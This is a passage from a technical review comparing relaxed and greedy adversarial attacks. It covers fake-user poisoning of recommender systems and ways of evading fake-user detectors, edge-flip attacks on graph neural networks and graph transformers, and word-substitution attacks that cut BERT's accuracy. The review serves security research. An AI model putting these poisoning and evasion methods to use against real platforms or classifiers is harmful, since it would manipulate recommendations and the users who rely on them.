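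The relaxed problem also treats a rating of 0 as a real, very low rating, but after step 4 the item is unrated. Suppose vectors have a single entry, three items all have the value 1, and λ = 1. Relaxed ratings of 5, 0 and 0 give the fake user a vector of 5/(1 + 3) = 1.25. Once the zeros become missing ratings, the vector is 5/(1 + 1) = 2.5.

The attack was nevertheless powerful. Fang and colleagues tested it on Amazon music ratings and on Yelp, with 20 fillers per fake user, recommendation lists of ten items and an attacker who had full knowledge of the recommender. They mainly compared it with PGA, an earlier projected-gradient attack that, by their description, chooses its fillers at random. The hit ratios are percentages.

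| Dataset | Fake users | No attack | PGA | Relaxed, 400 random users | Relaxed, all users | Relaxed, 400 influential users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | 44 | 0.17 | 9.45 | 9.42 | 13.55 | 15.21 |
| Music | 265 | 0.17 | 36.81 | 35.11 | 40.15 | 41.72 |
| Yelp | 58 | 0.15 | 16.23 | 16.47 | 23.04 | 22.62 |
| Yelp | 346 | 0.15 | 49.24 | 49.23 | 53.16 | 54.29 |

With 400 randomly chosen users in the surrogate, the relaxed attack did no better than PGA overall. PGA was ahead in four of the ten combinations of dataset and attack size: the two music rows above, music with 442 fake users (57.02% against 56.53%) and Yelp with 346. The version with influential users beat PGA in all ten, so choosing which users to count mattered as much as relaxing the ratings. Fang and colleagues did not test random, average or popular-item profiles, so their results do not show how much the whole procedure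 gains over a simple rule.

### What conversion discards

Chen and colleagues attack a different recommender but use the same conversion. This recommender finds the K users most similar to a given user and scores each item by summing those neighbours' ratings, weighted by similarity. A fake user outside the K nearest has no effect, so the surrogate rewards both entering the neighbourhood and raising the target's score.

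The next table shows how the conversion changes one profile, with a limit of two fillers. Similarity is the cosine of the angle between the fake user's ratings and a real user's ratings. The real user has not rated the target.

| Profile | A | B | C | D | Target | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user | 5 | 4 | 2 | 1 | – | – |
| Relaxed fake user | 4.8 | 4.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 0.802 |
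| Two largest fillers | 4.8 | 4.3 | – | – | 5 | 0.745 |
| Rounded ratings | 5 | 4 | – | – | 5 | 0.744 |
| Redrawn ratings | 2 | 4 | – | – | 5 | 0.571 |

Rounding the ratings to whole numbers barely reduces the fake user's similarity to the real user. Dropping C and D reduces it more, and redrawing the ratings reduces it most, because this user loves an item that most people dislike. If the real user's Kth neighbour has a similarity of 0.65, the fake user would have been a neighbour until the last step. The similarity falls less for a user with more ordinary tastes. If the draw for A had been 4, it would have been 0.70.

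Attackers redraw the ratings to make fake users look normal. When Fang and colleagues removed every user that a trained detector flagged, the hit ratio with 44 fake users on the music data fell from 9.45% to 0.43% for PGA and from 15.21% to 3.42% for their own attack. They attribute PGA's larger relative drop to its unnatural filler ratings.

However, normal-looking ratings alone are not enough to hide fake users from a detector. Huang, Mu and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, drew the ratings of their random profiles from fitted normal distributions too, and their detector still caught at least 98% of them. The detector missed between 23% and 38% of the fake users from their own attack, while wrongly flagging about 13% of real users.

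Huang and colleagues choose the fake user's items by training a "poison model", a copy of the recommender with an extra loss term that rewards it for recommending the target. They then take the items that this model predicts the fake user would like most. The victim is a neural network that takes the identities of a user and an item as input and predicts whether the user would choose the item. They don't optimise the fake user's ratings because ratings serve only as training labels, and following their effect through repeated training would take too long.

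The extra term includes, for each real user,

max( lowest log score in the list − log score of the target, −κ ).

Unlike the surrogate of Fang and colleagues, it compares the target only with the last item in the list, and it gives no further reward once the target leads that item by κ.

To vary the fillers, the attack multiplies each item's predicted score by a selection weight, which starts at 1 and is multiplied by δ each time a fake user takes the item. Suppose that three items have fixed predicted scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and each fake user takes one filler. The first two fake users take the first two items. If δ = 0.9, the third fake user takes the first item again, because its adjusted score of 0.81 is still the highest. If δ = 0.3, the third fake user takes the third item.

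The attack does not optimise ratings, so this rule discards none. But a high prediction only means that the altered copy associates the fake user with an item. The attack does not test whether adding that item as a filler would raise the target's hit ratio.

### How training responds to the fake data

Tang, Wen and Wang (2020), in *Revisiting Adversarially Learned Injection Attacks Against Recommender Systems*, identify an error that arises before any conversion. In the two-level form of poisoning, the fake data w affect the attacker's loss F partly through the trained parameters θ*, so the full slope is

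dF/dw = ∂F/∂w + (∂F/∂θ*)(∂θ*/∂w).

The first term treats the parameters as fixed. According to Tang and colleagues, four earlier attacks, including that of Fang and colleagues, ignored the second term. This is not quite true of Fang and colleagues' attack, whose formula lets item vectors respond to the fake ratings. But the formula holds the user vectors fixed, including the fake user's own, so its gradient is still wrong.

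The exact gradient comes from unrolling the training run. With step size α, each training step computes

θₗ = θₗ₋₁ − α ∇L(θₗ₋₁, w).

Let aₗ be the slope of F with respect to the parameters after step l, with L steps in total. The attacker computes it at the end of training and works backwards:

aₗ₋₁ = (I − αHₗ₋₁) aₗ.

Here H is again the Hessian of the training loss. The fake data enter at every step, and adding up their effects gives

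dF/dw = −α Σₗ Mₗ₋₁ᵀ aₗ,

where M = ∂²L/∂θ∂w describes how the data change the training gradient. If F also depends on w directly, the attacker adds ∂F/∂w.

A one-parameter model illustrates the sum. Let the training loss be ½(θ − w)², start at θ = 0 and take three gradient steps of size 0.5. The parameter moves to 0.5w, 0.75w and then 0.875w, so the true slope of θ with respect to w is 0.875. The last step contributes 0.5, the middle step 0.25 and the first step 0.125. Unrolling only the last step would recover 57% of the slope, and treating θ as fixed would give zero.

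The calculation requires the parameters from every training step. For a model with m parameters trained for L steps, each update of the fake data takes extra memory and time proportional to Lm. The matrix factorisation model that Tang and colleagues trained on Gowalla, a dataset of visits to places, had about 3.5 million parameters, so storing 100 versions of it would take about 1.4 gigabytes.

One experiment measured the gain from unrolling more training steps, using synthetic data with 900 real users, 100 fake users and 300 items. The attacker updated the fake clicks 50 times and trained a matrix factorisation model for 100 steps before each update. Unrolling the last 5% of the steps gave a hit ratio of 36.8%, and unrolling all of them gave 56.8%.

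Every version in this test converted the fake data to clicks by the same rule, so the difference comes from the gradient, not the rounding. The rule sets values of at least 0.2 to 1 and all others to 0, and the algorithm as printed applies it after every update. An update therefore adds a missing click if it raises the value by at least 0.2, but removes an existing click only if it lowers the value by more than 0.8. The rule erases smaller changes, even when their direction is accurate. An exact gradient also doesn't remove the finite-step error. Tang and colleagues do not report the attacker's loss before conversion, so the effect of rounding on it is unknown.

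A more exact gradient did not always give a stronger attack. With an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs each item's clicks, unrolling many training steps clearly beat ignoring how training responds to the fake users. But unrolling only some of the steps worked better than unrolling all of them. Tang and colleagues suspect that some noise in the gradient helps the attack reach a better local optimum.

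On Gowalla, they added 131 fake users to about 13,100 real ones and promoted sets of five places, counting a hit if any of the five appeared in a list of 50 recommendations. They generated the fake users' clicks using a matrix factorisation model, unrolling 10% of its training steps, and then trained other recommenders on the same data. For popular places, the hit ratio rose from 15.0% to 25.5% on a neighbourhood-based recommender but only from 11.8% to 12.5% on a neural one. For places in the less popular half, it rose 37-fold on a matrix factorisation model, from 0.05% to 1.83%, but this gain of 1.78 percentage points was smaller than the 3.9 points for popular places on the same model.

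An attack that ignored part of the training response transferred much less well in most cases. It also used a different algorithm to train its model, so this comparison isolates the effect of the omission less well than the synthetic test does. Random clicks sometimes promoted the target too, but their effect varied widely between victims.

### Where simple profiles do as well

Simple rules rarely do as well as the optimised attack when that attack is designed for the recommender system it is used against. Chen and colleagues compared all four rules with their relaxed attack on lists of 20 items. The table gives hit ratios, in percent, for randomly chosen targets when the number of fake users is 1% of the number of real users.

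| Dataset | Fake users | No attack | Random | Average | Popular | Co-visitation | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FilmTrust | 15 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 8.81 |
| MovieLens | 9 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 1.07 | 2.02 |
| Amazon video | 24 | 0.36 | 1.84 | 2.30 | 2.13 | 4.37 | 13.04 |

In the experiments, the attacks tied only on MovieLens, where five fake users left the hit ratio at zero under every attack for targets with fewer than five ratings. On Amazon, co-visitation nearly matched the relaxed attack for targets that were already popular, reaching 30.0% with 24 fake users compared with 30.9%.

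On MovieLens, the random, average and popular-item profiles had no effect. Users rated 106 items on average, so real users probably shared far more rated items with one another than with a random profile, which kept fake users out of the nearest neighbours.

Huang and colleagues compared random and popular-item profiles with their own attack and PGA. The next table shows their tests with lists of ten in which a simple profile matched or beat either optimised attack. ML-100K and ML-1M are film datasets with 943 and 6,040 users, and Last.fm is a music dataset with 701 users. Hit ratios are percentages, and the numbers of fake users are rounded.

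| Test | Dataset | Fake users | Targets | Random | Popular | PGA | Huang et al. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim known | ML-100K | 5 | Unpopular | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| | ML-100K | 9 | Unpopular | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| | Last.fm | 4 | Random | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| | Last.fm | 4 | Unpopular | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| | Last.fm | 35 | Random | 2.16 | 1.76 | 2.10 | 2.43 |
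| | Last.fm | 35 | Unpopular | 1.18 | 0.94 | 1.18 | 1.61 |
| | ML-1M | 302 | Random | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| | ML-1M | 302 | Unpopular | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| 30% of ratings known | ML-1M | 302 | Random | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 30% of users known | ML-1M | 302 | Random | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.91 |
| Different network | ML-100K | 5 | Random | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| | ML-100K | 5 | Unpopular | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
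| | ML-100K | 9 | Unpopular | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| | ML-100K | 28 | Random | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.99 |
| | Last.fm | 4 | Random | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| | Last.fm | 7 | Random | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| | Last.fm | 7 | Unpopular | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| | Last.fm | 21 | Random | 0.88 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| | Last.fm | 35 | Random | 1.89 | 1.60 | 1.52 | 2.14 |
| | Last.fm | 35 | Unpopular | 1.01 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 1.84 |
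| Detector in place | ML-100K | 5 | Random | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| | ML-100K | 9 | Random | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| | ML-100K | 28 | Random | 0.23 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.45 |

Simple profiles also matched or beat PGA on ML-100K with nine fake users, unpopular targets and other list lengths. Random profiles, popular-item profiles and PGA all reached 0.02% for lists of five. They reached 0.05%, 0.06% and 0.04% respectively for lists of 15, and 0.06%, 0.07% and 0.06% for lists of 20. In another ML-100K test, where fake users did not automatically rate the target, a simple profile matched or narrowly beat PGA at every attack size from 5 to 47 fake users, but all three methods stayed between 0.24% and 0.28%, against 0.25% without an attack.

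Simple profiles beat the attack by Huang and colleagues in only three tests and tied with it in one, always with nine or fewer fake users. The margins are tiny. On Last.fm, the difference between 0.20% and 0.15% is a third of one real user. All the attacks were weak with so few fake users, so these cases don't show that random fillers are a better choice.

On ML-1M, when the attacker knew 30% of the ratings, random profiles reached about 18 more real users than PGA did. Random profiles don't depend on patterns in the data, so they don't get worse when the attacker sees less of it.

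PGA was also used against a victim it was not designed for. Huang and colleagues converted every positive rating to 1 before training, which erased any gain from optimising the sizes of PGA's ratings. If PGA chooses its fillers at random, as Fang and colleagues describe, its profiles then differ little from random ones. The near ties are therefore evidence against optimising ratings when the victim's training discards their sizes, but they are little evidence about relaxation in general. In Wu and colleagues' attack on preferences over Amazon products, by contrast, the simple rule beat a gradient attack aimed at the same kind of neural model.

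### When the order of items matters

A sequential recommender predicts a user's next item from the order of earlier ones, so each fake user needs an ordered list of items. With repeats allowed, there are 10⁴⁰ possible lists of ten items from a catalogue of 10,000. An attacker can relax the choice at each position with weights or embeddings, as with words in a text.

A simple way to choose a fake user's items is to alternate the target item T with other items, as in A, T, B, T, C, T. If the recommender learns to predict each item from the preceding ones, this list gives it three training examples in which T is the right answer, each after a different history. The rule needs no gradient, so it is a natural baseline for any optimised list.

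*Black-Box Attacks on Sequential Recommenders via Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) presents an attack that does not require the recommender's training data. The attacker sends artificial item sequences to the recommender, records its recommendations and trains a copy to reproduce them. The attacker then uses the copy's gradients to guide either an evasion attack on a real user's history or a poisoning attack with fake users. Both attacks worked against the original recommender. *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems* (2026) cites a later method that uses large language models for this kind of extraction.

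A copy is useful even to an attacker who doesn't trust its gradients. In an evasion attack, the attacker can run alternating, random and optimised lists through the copy once each, without querying the victim again, and use whichever scores best.

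## Adding and removing edges in graphs

A graph neural network classifies nodes by combining each node's features with those of its neighbours. Each layer of a graph convolutional network (GCN), a common victim in attack studies, computes

hᵢ ← max(0, Σⱼ W hⱼ aᵢⱼ / √(dᵢdⱼ)),

where hⱼ is the feature vector of node j, W is a learned matrix, and aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins i and j and 0 otherwise. Every node counts as its own neighbour, and dᵢ is the number of i's neighbours. In a citation network, an edge between a physics paper and a biology paper mixes biology features into the physics paper, and a second layer passes them on to that paper's neighbours.

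The attacker may add or remove at most k edges. A global attack tries to make the model misclassify as many nodes as possible, while a local attack targets a single node. Graphs suit relaxation well because the formula accepts any edge weight between 0 and 1. Relaxed attacks on graphs have often beaten greedy ones, though it is less clear whether relaxation is the reason.

### Relaxed and greedy attacks on citation networks

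Xu and colleagues attacked GCNs trained on two citation networks, Cora and Citeseer, with a budget of 5% of the edges, or about 250 flips on Cora. Their attack takes 200 projected gradient steps on the edge fractions before its 20 random draws. They compared it with three other attacks:

- DICE, short for "delete edges internally, connect externally", is a simple rule. It removes random edges between nodes of the same class and adds random edges between classes.
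- Metattack, the poisoning attack of Zügner and Günnemann, uses gradients to estimate how each flip would change the loss after retraining. It makes the flip with the best estimate and repeats.
- The greedy attack is a version of Metattack that ignores retraining, which makes it the fairest comparison when the network is fixed.

Xu and colleagues also tested a min-max version of the relaxed attack, which retrains the network for 20 steps between changes to the edges. The table gives the percentage of test nodes that the GCN misclassified.

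| Attack | Cora, fixed | Citeseer, fixed | Cora, retrained | Citeseer, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 28.9 | – | – |
| DICE | 18.9 | 29.8 | – | – |
| Metattack | 22.7 | 31.2 | 29.6 | 39.7 |
| Greedy | 25.2 | 34.6 | – | – |
| Relaxed, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 36.0 | – | – |
| Relaxed, margin loss | 27.8 | 37.1 | – | – |
| Min-max, cross-entropy | 26.4 | 34.1 | 30.8 | 37.5 |
| Min-max, margin loss | 26.0 | 34.7 | 30.5 | 39.6 |

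On Cora, the relaxed attack raised the fixed network's error rate by 9.8 percentage points, and the greedy attack raised it by 7.0. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the difference, because a greedy attack that computes one gradient per flip needs about 250 gradients on Cora.

The advantage nearly disappears when the network is retrained. The best relaxed attack beat Metattack by 1.2 points on Cora and trailed it by 0.1 on Citeseer. Xu and colleagues add that their retraining procedure may have produced poor weights, which alone would raise the error rate. Attackers can also relax poisoning attacks more directly. Meta-PGD, mentioned in *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023), applies projected gradient descent to poisoning.

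DICE had almost no effect. Its principle is sensible, but it doesn't account for how confident the network is about each node, so it probably wastes many flips on nodes whose classification a single edge cannot change.

### How the loss changes the ranking

The greedy attack may have been weaker than the relaxed one because of its surrogate loss. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues compared several losses for both kinds of attack in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021). The next table gives a GCN's accuracy on Cora ML, a citation network with 2,800 nodes, after an attack with a budget of 10% of the edges. The accuracy was 82.7% without an attack, and lower numbers mean stronger attacks.

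| Surrogate loss | Greedy | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 73.6 | 72.0 |
| Margin loss that stops at misclassification | 70.9 | 75.1 |
| Cross-entropy on correctly classified nodes only | 64.1 | 73.6 |
| Tanh of the margin | 65.3 | 66.2 |

The relaxed attack beat the greedy attack only with ordinary cross-entropy, which is probably the loss Xu and colleagues used for it. When each method used its best loss, the greedy attack was ahead by 2.1 points. On Citeseer, it was ahead by 2.5 points (56.9% against 59.4%).

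Counting only correctly classified nodes keeps the attack from using its budget on nodes that are already misclassified. This improved the greedy attack by 9.5 points but made the relaxed attack slightly weaker.

Geisler and colleagues trace this difference to the projection. Once the network misclassifies a node, the edges responsible no longer receive a gradient, but the projection still subtracts the same amount from every edge to keep the total within budget. An edge with a fraction of 0.6 that loses 0.05 per step falls to 0.4 after four steps, and the network may then classify the node correctly again. The node can keep alternating between correct and incorrect classification. Greedy attacks avoid this because their flips stay in place.

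The tanh loss applies tanh to the strongest wrong label's score minus the correct label's score. It is steepest where the two scores are equal, so the attack focuses on nodes whose predicted labels are easy to change. It still has some slope just past that point, so the attack continues to favor the edge changes that caused a node to be misclassified.

Geisler and colleagues computed all flips on the GCN and then applied them to other networks. The relaxed flips transferred better than the greedy ones to some of these networks. PPRGo, which weights nodes by a measure of closeness in the graph, had an accuracy of 70.4% under the relaxed attack and 72.4% under the greedy one. For a GCN that first simplifies the graph by singular value decomposition, the figures were 71.9% and 75.1%. But the greedy flips did more damage to two other defended versions of the GCN.

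### Graphs with millions of nodes

The relaxed attack of Xu and colleagues needs a variable for every pair of nodes. On PubMed, a citation network with 19,717 nodes, an attack of this kind takes about 20 gigabytes of memory. Geisler and colleagues avoid this with projected randomized block coordinate descent (PR-BCD), which works on a small random sample of the possible edges:

1. Draw a random block of b possible edges and start their fractions at almost zero.
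2. Take a gradient step on these fractions and project them onto the budget.
3. Keep the edges whose fractions are above zero and replace the others with new random edges. If more than half are above zero, discard the smallest so that half of the block is new.
4. After a set number of rounds, stop replacing edges and continue with gradient steps alone.
5. Test the k edges with the largest fractions and several random draws, and keep the best set within the budget.

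The extra memory grows with the block size b instead of with the square of the number of nodes. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used a block of one million edges on arXiv, a citation network with 169,000 nodes and about 14 billion node pairs. The attack replaced edges in the block for 200 rounds, so it considered at most 1.4% of the pairs.

Such a small sample can be enough because the attacker doesn't need the best edge. If one pair in a thousand is useful, a block of a million pairs contains about a thousand useful ones. Geisler and colleagues found that on small graphs, PR-BCD did about as well as the full relaxed attack over a wide range of block sizes. Block size mattered more on larger graphs, though running the attack for more rounds partly made up for a small block.

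On the arXiv graph, training the network and running the attack took less than two minutes in total. On a graph of 2.4 million products, changing about 2% of the edges reduced accuracy to below 60%, roughly that of a network that ignores the edges. A local version of the attack ran on a graph of 111 million papers with 11 gigabytes of memory. By extrapolation, earlier attacks would have needed about an exabyte (a billion gigabytes).

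The savings come from the random blocks, which a greedy attack can also use. Geisler and colleagues' greedy version, GR-BCD, flips the edges with the largest gradients in each block and then draws a new block. As *On the Adversarial Robustness of Graph Contrastive Learning Methods* (2023) notes, GR-BCD's block can be smaller than the budget, which reduces memory use further. GR-BCD's weakness is that it rarely reverses an early flip, but in the Cora ML test it still lowered the GCN's accuracy to 62.2%, compared with 64.5% for PR-BCD.

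### The fewest edges that change one node

Nettack, an early local attack, replaces the victim with a simplified linear network and greedily chooses the edge flips that do the most damage to that network. In tests on Cora ML, Geisler and colleagues found a local version of PR-BCD slightly stronger than Nettack across the networks and budgets they tried. They attribute this to Nettack's linear substitute. PR-BCD uses the victim's own gradients, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relaxation.

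Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Minimum Topology Attacks for Graph Neural Networks*, state that earlier work has proved relaxed attacks much better than greedy search, citing two papers. In the first, Xu and colleagues compare global attacks experimentally and find that relaxed attacks lead by two to three points, though most of this lead disappears after retraining. In the second, Liu and colleagues (2019) study data poisoning. Neither paper directly tests local attacks on a trained network, which Zhang and colleagues mainly study.

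The MiBTack attack looks for the smallest number of edge flips that makes the network misclassify a chosen node. In each round, it takes a gradient step and keeps only as many non-zero fractions as the current budget allows. It then rounds these up to 1 and tests the resulting graph, so it checks real flips throughout the search instead of only at the end. If the network misclassifies the node, the budget shrinks by 10% or by one edge, whichever is more. Otherwise, it grows by the same rule.

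The table gives the total number of flips needed to make the model misclassify all 250 target nodes. Polblogs is a network of political blogs. SGC is a GCN without the non-linear steps, and APPNP gathers information from a larger neighbourhood. The rule is a version of DICE that adds edges to nodes of one chosen wrong class.

| Dataset and victim | Rule | Greedy, by gradient | Nettack | MiBTack |
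|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, SGC | 1,155 | 437 | 443 | 385 |
| Cora, APPNP | 1,237 | 683 | 679 | 507 |
| Polblogs, GCN | 7,261 | 2,038 | 2,011 | 1,961 |
| Polblogs, SGC | 7,304 | 3,518 | 3,660 | 3,328 |
| Polblogs, APPNP | 7,543 | 5,619 | 5,739 | 5,494 |
| PubMed, GCN | 1,386 | 357 | 354 | 348 |
| PubMed, SGC | 1,346 | 368 | 359 | 364 |
| PubMed, APPNP | 1,241 | 529 | 514 | 527 |

On Cora with APPNP, MiBTack used 25% fewer flips than the better greedy attack. On Polblogs it used 2% to 5% fewer, but on PubMed Nettack needed fewer flips than MiBTack against two of the three networks. The PubMed nodes needed only about 1.4 flips each when the victim was a GCN. If one flip is enough, there is no combination to optimise, and an attacker can find that flip by testing candidates one at a time.

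Part of the saving also comes from MiBTack's starting point. Before the search, it estimates which wrong class is easiest to reach and makes a first move toward it. Against a GCN on Cora, MiBTack needed 330 flips with this start and 364 without it, while a greedy variant needed 385. The greedy variant apparently lacked this start too, since its totals on Polblogs and PubMed equal those of the plain greedy attack. If so, the relaxed search accounts for only 21 of the 55 flips saved.

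Zhang and colleagues also tested two other attacks on PubMed with a GCN. The attack of Xu and colleagues made 742 flips, and PR-BCD made 770. These totals are weak evidence about relaxation because both attacks had a fixed budget equal to each node's degree, the number of edges it has, and nothing made them stop after the first successful flip.

### Degrees and distances

Fractional edges can mislead an attacker because every edge also changes the degrees in the GCN formula. Suppose node i has a count of 2 (itself and one neighbour) and node j has a count of 1 (only itself). An edge between them with fraction s has the weight

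s / √((2 + s)(1 + s)).

The slope at s = 0 is 0.71, which overestimates the whole edge's weight of 0.41 by 73%. Half an edge has a weight of 0.26, or 63% of the whole edge's weight. If both nodes have a count of 50, the slope overestimates the weight by only 2%. The error is therefore largest for nodes with few neighbours, which are often the easiest to attack.

Some networks don't accept fractional edges. A graph transformer lets every node draw on all the others, with weights known as attention, and receives the graph's structure as additional features. One such network, Graphormer, looks up a learned vector for each node's degree (its number of neighbours) and a learned number for the shortest-path distance between each pair of nodes. It has no entry for a node with 2.3 neighbours. Distances are also whole numbers of steps, so they jump when an edge appears.

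### Relaxing graph transformers

Foth, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers*, replace these features with continuous versions. Their relaxed network must match the original on every real graph, change continuously between graphs, and need little extra computation.

For degrees, they interpolate between table entries, so a degree of 2.3 gets 70% of the vector for 2 and 30% of the vector for 3. For distances, they give an edge with fraction a the length 1/a, so a whole edge has length 1 and a missing edge is infinitely long. They then find the shortest path using these lengths and interpolate again.

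Under this definition, adding and removing edges affect distances differently. Suppose an attacker considers adding an edge between two nodes that are four steps apart. At a fraction of 0.1, the new edge has length 10, so the shortest path is still the old one. The distance starts to fall only when the fraction exceeds 0.25, and reaches 2.5 at 0.4. Below 0.25, the distance between the two nodes provides no gradient for raising the fraction, though their degrees may. Removing 10% of an existing edge immediately lengthens it from 1 to 1.11.

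A second transformer, SAN, uses separate attention for connected and unconnected pairs of nodes. Foth and colleagues include every pair in both, weighted by *a* in the first and 1 − *a* in the second. SAN also uses eigenvectors of a matrix built from the edges. The eigenvectors' gradients are unstable when two eigenvalues nearly coincide, so Foth and colleagues approximate how small edge changes affect the eigenvectors. The approximation is exact on the original graph but not after edges are fully added or removed, so it meets their first requirement only in part. A third transformer, GRIT, uses random-walk probabilities, which can be computed with fractional edges without modification.

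The researchers also attack graphs by inserting new nodes. They calculate the probability that a new node is present as 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each of its edges fails to connect it. For example, if a new node's edges to two existing nodes have probabilities 0.5 and 0.4, the node is present with probability 1 − 0.5 · 0.6 = 0.7, and the network weights it accordingly.

Foth and colleagues tested the relaxed attacks with 125 gradient steps and 20 random draws, and gave random search the same number of evaluations. On graphs of Reddit discussions, random search never worked well, while the relaxed attacks were much stronger against most networks. Against SAN, however, edge flips computed on an ordinary GCN did more damage than SAN's own relaxed attack, possibly because the eigenvector approximation made the gradients noisy. In tests on fake-news detection with inserted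 nodes, changing 2% of the edges could halve a network's accuracy.

Random changes were surprisingly effective on CLUSTER, a dataset of artificial graphs in which only one node per cluster has a label. Foth and colleagues found that most of the changes the relaxed attacks made to these graphs involved the labelled nodes. A rule that changes only edges at labelled nodes might therefore do much of the same damage without a gradient, but they did not test one.

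They also did not test greedy search on the transformers. A greedy attack that ranks flips by gradient would need the same continuous features, since the tables provide no slopes. It would also be at a disadvantage with distances, because when every edge is either present or absent, the slope of a distance with respect to a missing edge is zero whenever another path joins the two nodes. A relaxed attack can get a useful slope once the edge's fraction is large enough to shorten the path.

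## Replacing words and tokens

Each choice in a relaxed attack on text has far more options than in an attack on a graph. An edge is either present or absent, but each position in a text can have more than 100,000 candidates. A weighted average of many embeddings does not resemble the embedding of any word the network was trained on.

### Early attacks on text classifiers

Yang, Chen and colleagues compared Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack on three classifiers: a convolutional network for film reviews, a recurrent network that sorts questions into ten topics, and a convolutional network that reads news articles character by character. Greedy Attack was the strongest method on all three. With two words changed, it lowered the film-review network's accuracy by 75%, compared with 25% for Gumbel Attack. Human readers' accuracy fell by only 10.5% and 7.5%, respectively. On the news classifier,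 Greedy Attack reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing by changing five characters.

Gumbel Attack trains one network to select the positions to change and another to select the replacements. During training, the victim receives mixtures of embeddings. If the first network gives a position the weight u, the word's embedding e becomes (1 − u)e + u·e₀, where e₀ is the embedding of an empty position. The second network then mixes the embeddings of the permitted substitutes in the same way. Since the trained networks alter texts without querying the victim, the gap between 75% and 25% reflects both the benefit of querying and any loss from the relaxation.

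On film reviews, the dataset with the fewest training texts, the gradients of the relaxed objective were so noisy that Yang and colleagues also used discrete search. They first trained the second network on the measured effects of real substitutions in 1,000 texts. Even with training included, Gumbel Attack took the least time per text of all the methods. Its changes to film reviews also worked about as well on two other networks, while Greedy Attack's changes were less effective on them.

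Guo and colleagues optimise each text separately, with one score per vocabulary token at each position. Each step draws a batch of Gumbel-softmax samples, computes the margin loss and adds two penalties. The first is the negative log-likelihood of the altered text under a separate language model, which measures how unnatural the text is. The second compares contextual embeddings to measure how far the text has moved from its original meaning. Both penalties can be computed on mixtures of tokens, so the attack can balance naturalness against success at every step, whereas a search over lists of substitutes has to fix the permitted words beforehand.

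After optimising the probabilities, Guo and colleagues draw whole texts from them and test these one at a time until the victim model misclassifies one or they reach a limit. Against BERT on a news dataset, the attack cut accuracy from 94.2% to 2.5%, though their table lists the starting accuracy as 95.1%. BERT-Attack, an earlier attack that replaces words by search, left it at 10.6%. Guo and colleagues' attack also brought accuracy below 10% in almost all of their other tests, in one case from 87.6% to 0.1%.

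The comparison with BERT-Attack does not isolate the effect of the relaxation, because BERT-Attack only queries the victim model, while Guo and colleagues use its gradients. The two attacks also keep the text natural by different means. Isolating the effect would require comparing the relaxation with a gradient-guided search that uses the same penalties.

### When little is left to optimise

An attacker who can only query the victim model can still estimate a gradient from its outputs. Berger and colleagues built DiscreteZOO to do this and expected it to improve on existing searches. For each word, DiscreteZOO samples similar words from an embedding space that the attacker supplies, tests them in the text, and divides each change in the objective by the distance between the embeddings of the original and sampled words. It averages these slopes to get a direction, moves the original word's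 embedding that way, and picks the closest existing word.

Suppose one neighbour is 1 unit away along the first axis and raises the gain by 0.2, and another is 2 units away along the second axis and lowers it by 0.2. The slopes are 0.2 and −0.1, so the average direction is (0.1, −0.05), towards the first neighbour and away from the second. The attacker already knows that the first neighbour helps, so the estimate is useful only if it leads to an untested word that raises the gain more.

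The table shows results for BERT on film reviews. Without constraints, each word had up to 50 candidates. With constraints, a substitute needed the same part of speech as the original word and a cosine similarity to it of at least 0.9, and the whole text had to stay close to the original in meaning.

| Method | Success, no constraints (%) | Queries | Words changed (%) | Success, constraints (%) | Queries |
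|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 100.0 | 1,111.5 | 9.2 | 20.6 | 35.0 |
| Word importance ranking | 99.6 | 153.8 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 30.1 |
| DiscreteZOO | 97.9 | 118.7 | 17.8 | 20.4 | 33.2 |
| Random, repeated passes | 98.7 | 15.9 | 37.5 | 17.3 | 15.1 |
| Random, one pass | 68.3 | 12.2 | 50.6 | 11.5 | 5.4 |
| Farthest candidate | 78.3 | 10.6 | 27.1 | 12.3 | 5.3 |

Without constraints, DiscreteZOO needed over seven times as many queries as random search with repeated passes and succeeded slightly less often, but it changed less than half as many words. This random search was the only method that could change the same word more than once, which gave it an advantage.

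The comparison with word importance ranking is more informative about the estimated gradient. DiscreteZOO used 23% fewer queries, but its success rate was 1.7 points lower and it changed slightly more words. Even the reduction in queries may have little to do with the gradient. DiscreteZOO samples at most 25 of the 50 candidates and stops as soon as one flips the label, which would reduce queries even if it never computed a direction.

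Always taking the farthest candidate succeeded more often than taking a random one, and much more often than taking the closest, which succeeded in 55.5% of cases. Distance is therefore a low-compute heuristic for ranking candidates against this victim model. It is risky if the attacker must also preserve the meaning, since a distant word is more likely to change it.

With constraints, words had an average of 0.72 permitted substitutes, but many had none. Words with at least one substitute averaged 2.63, which implies that only about 27% of the vocabulary could be replaced. With so few options, DiscreteZOO usually samples every permitted substitute, which leaves no untested words to find using the gradient. Its success rate on film reviews was the same in all three runs, even though the method is random.

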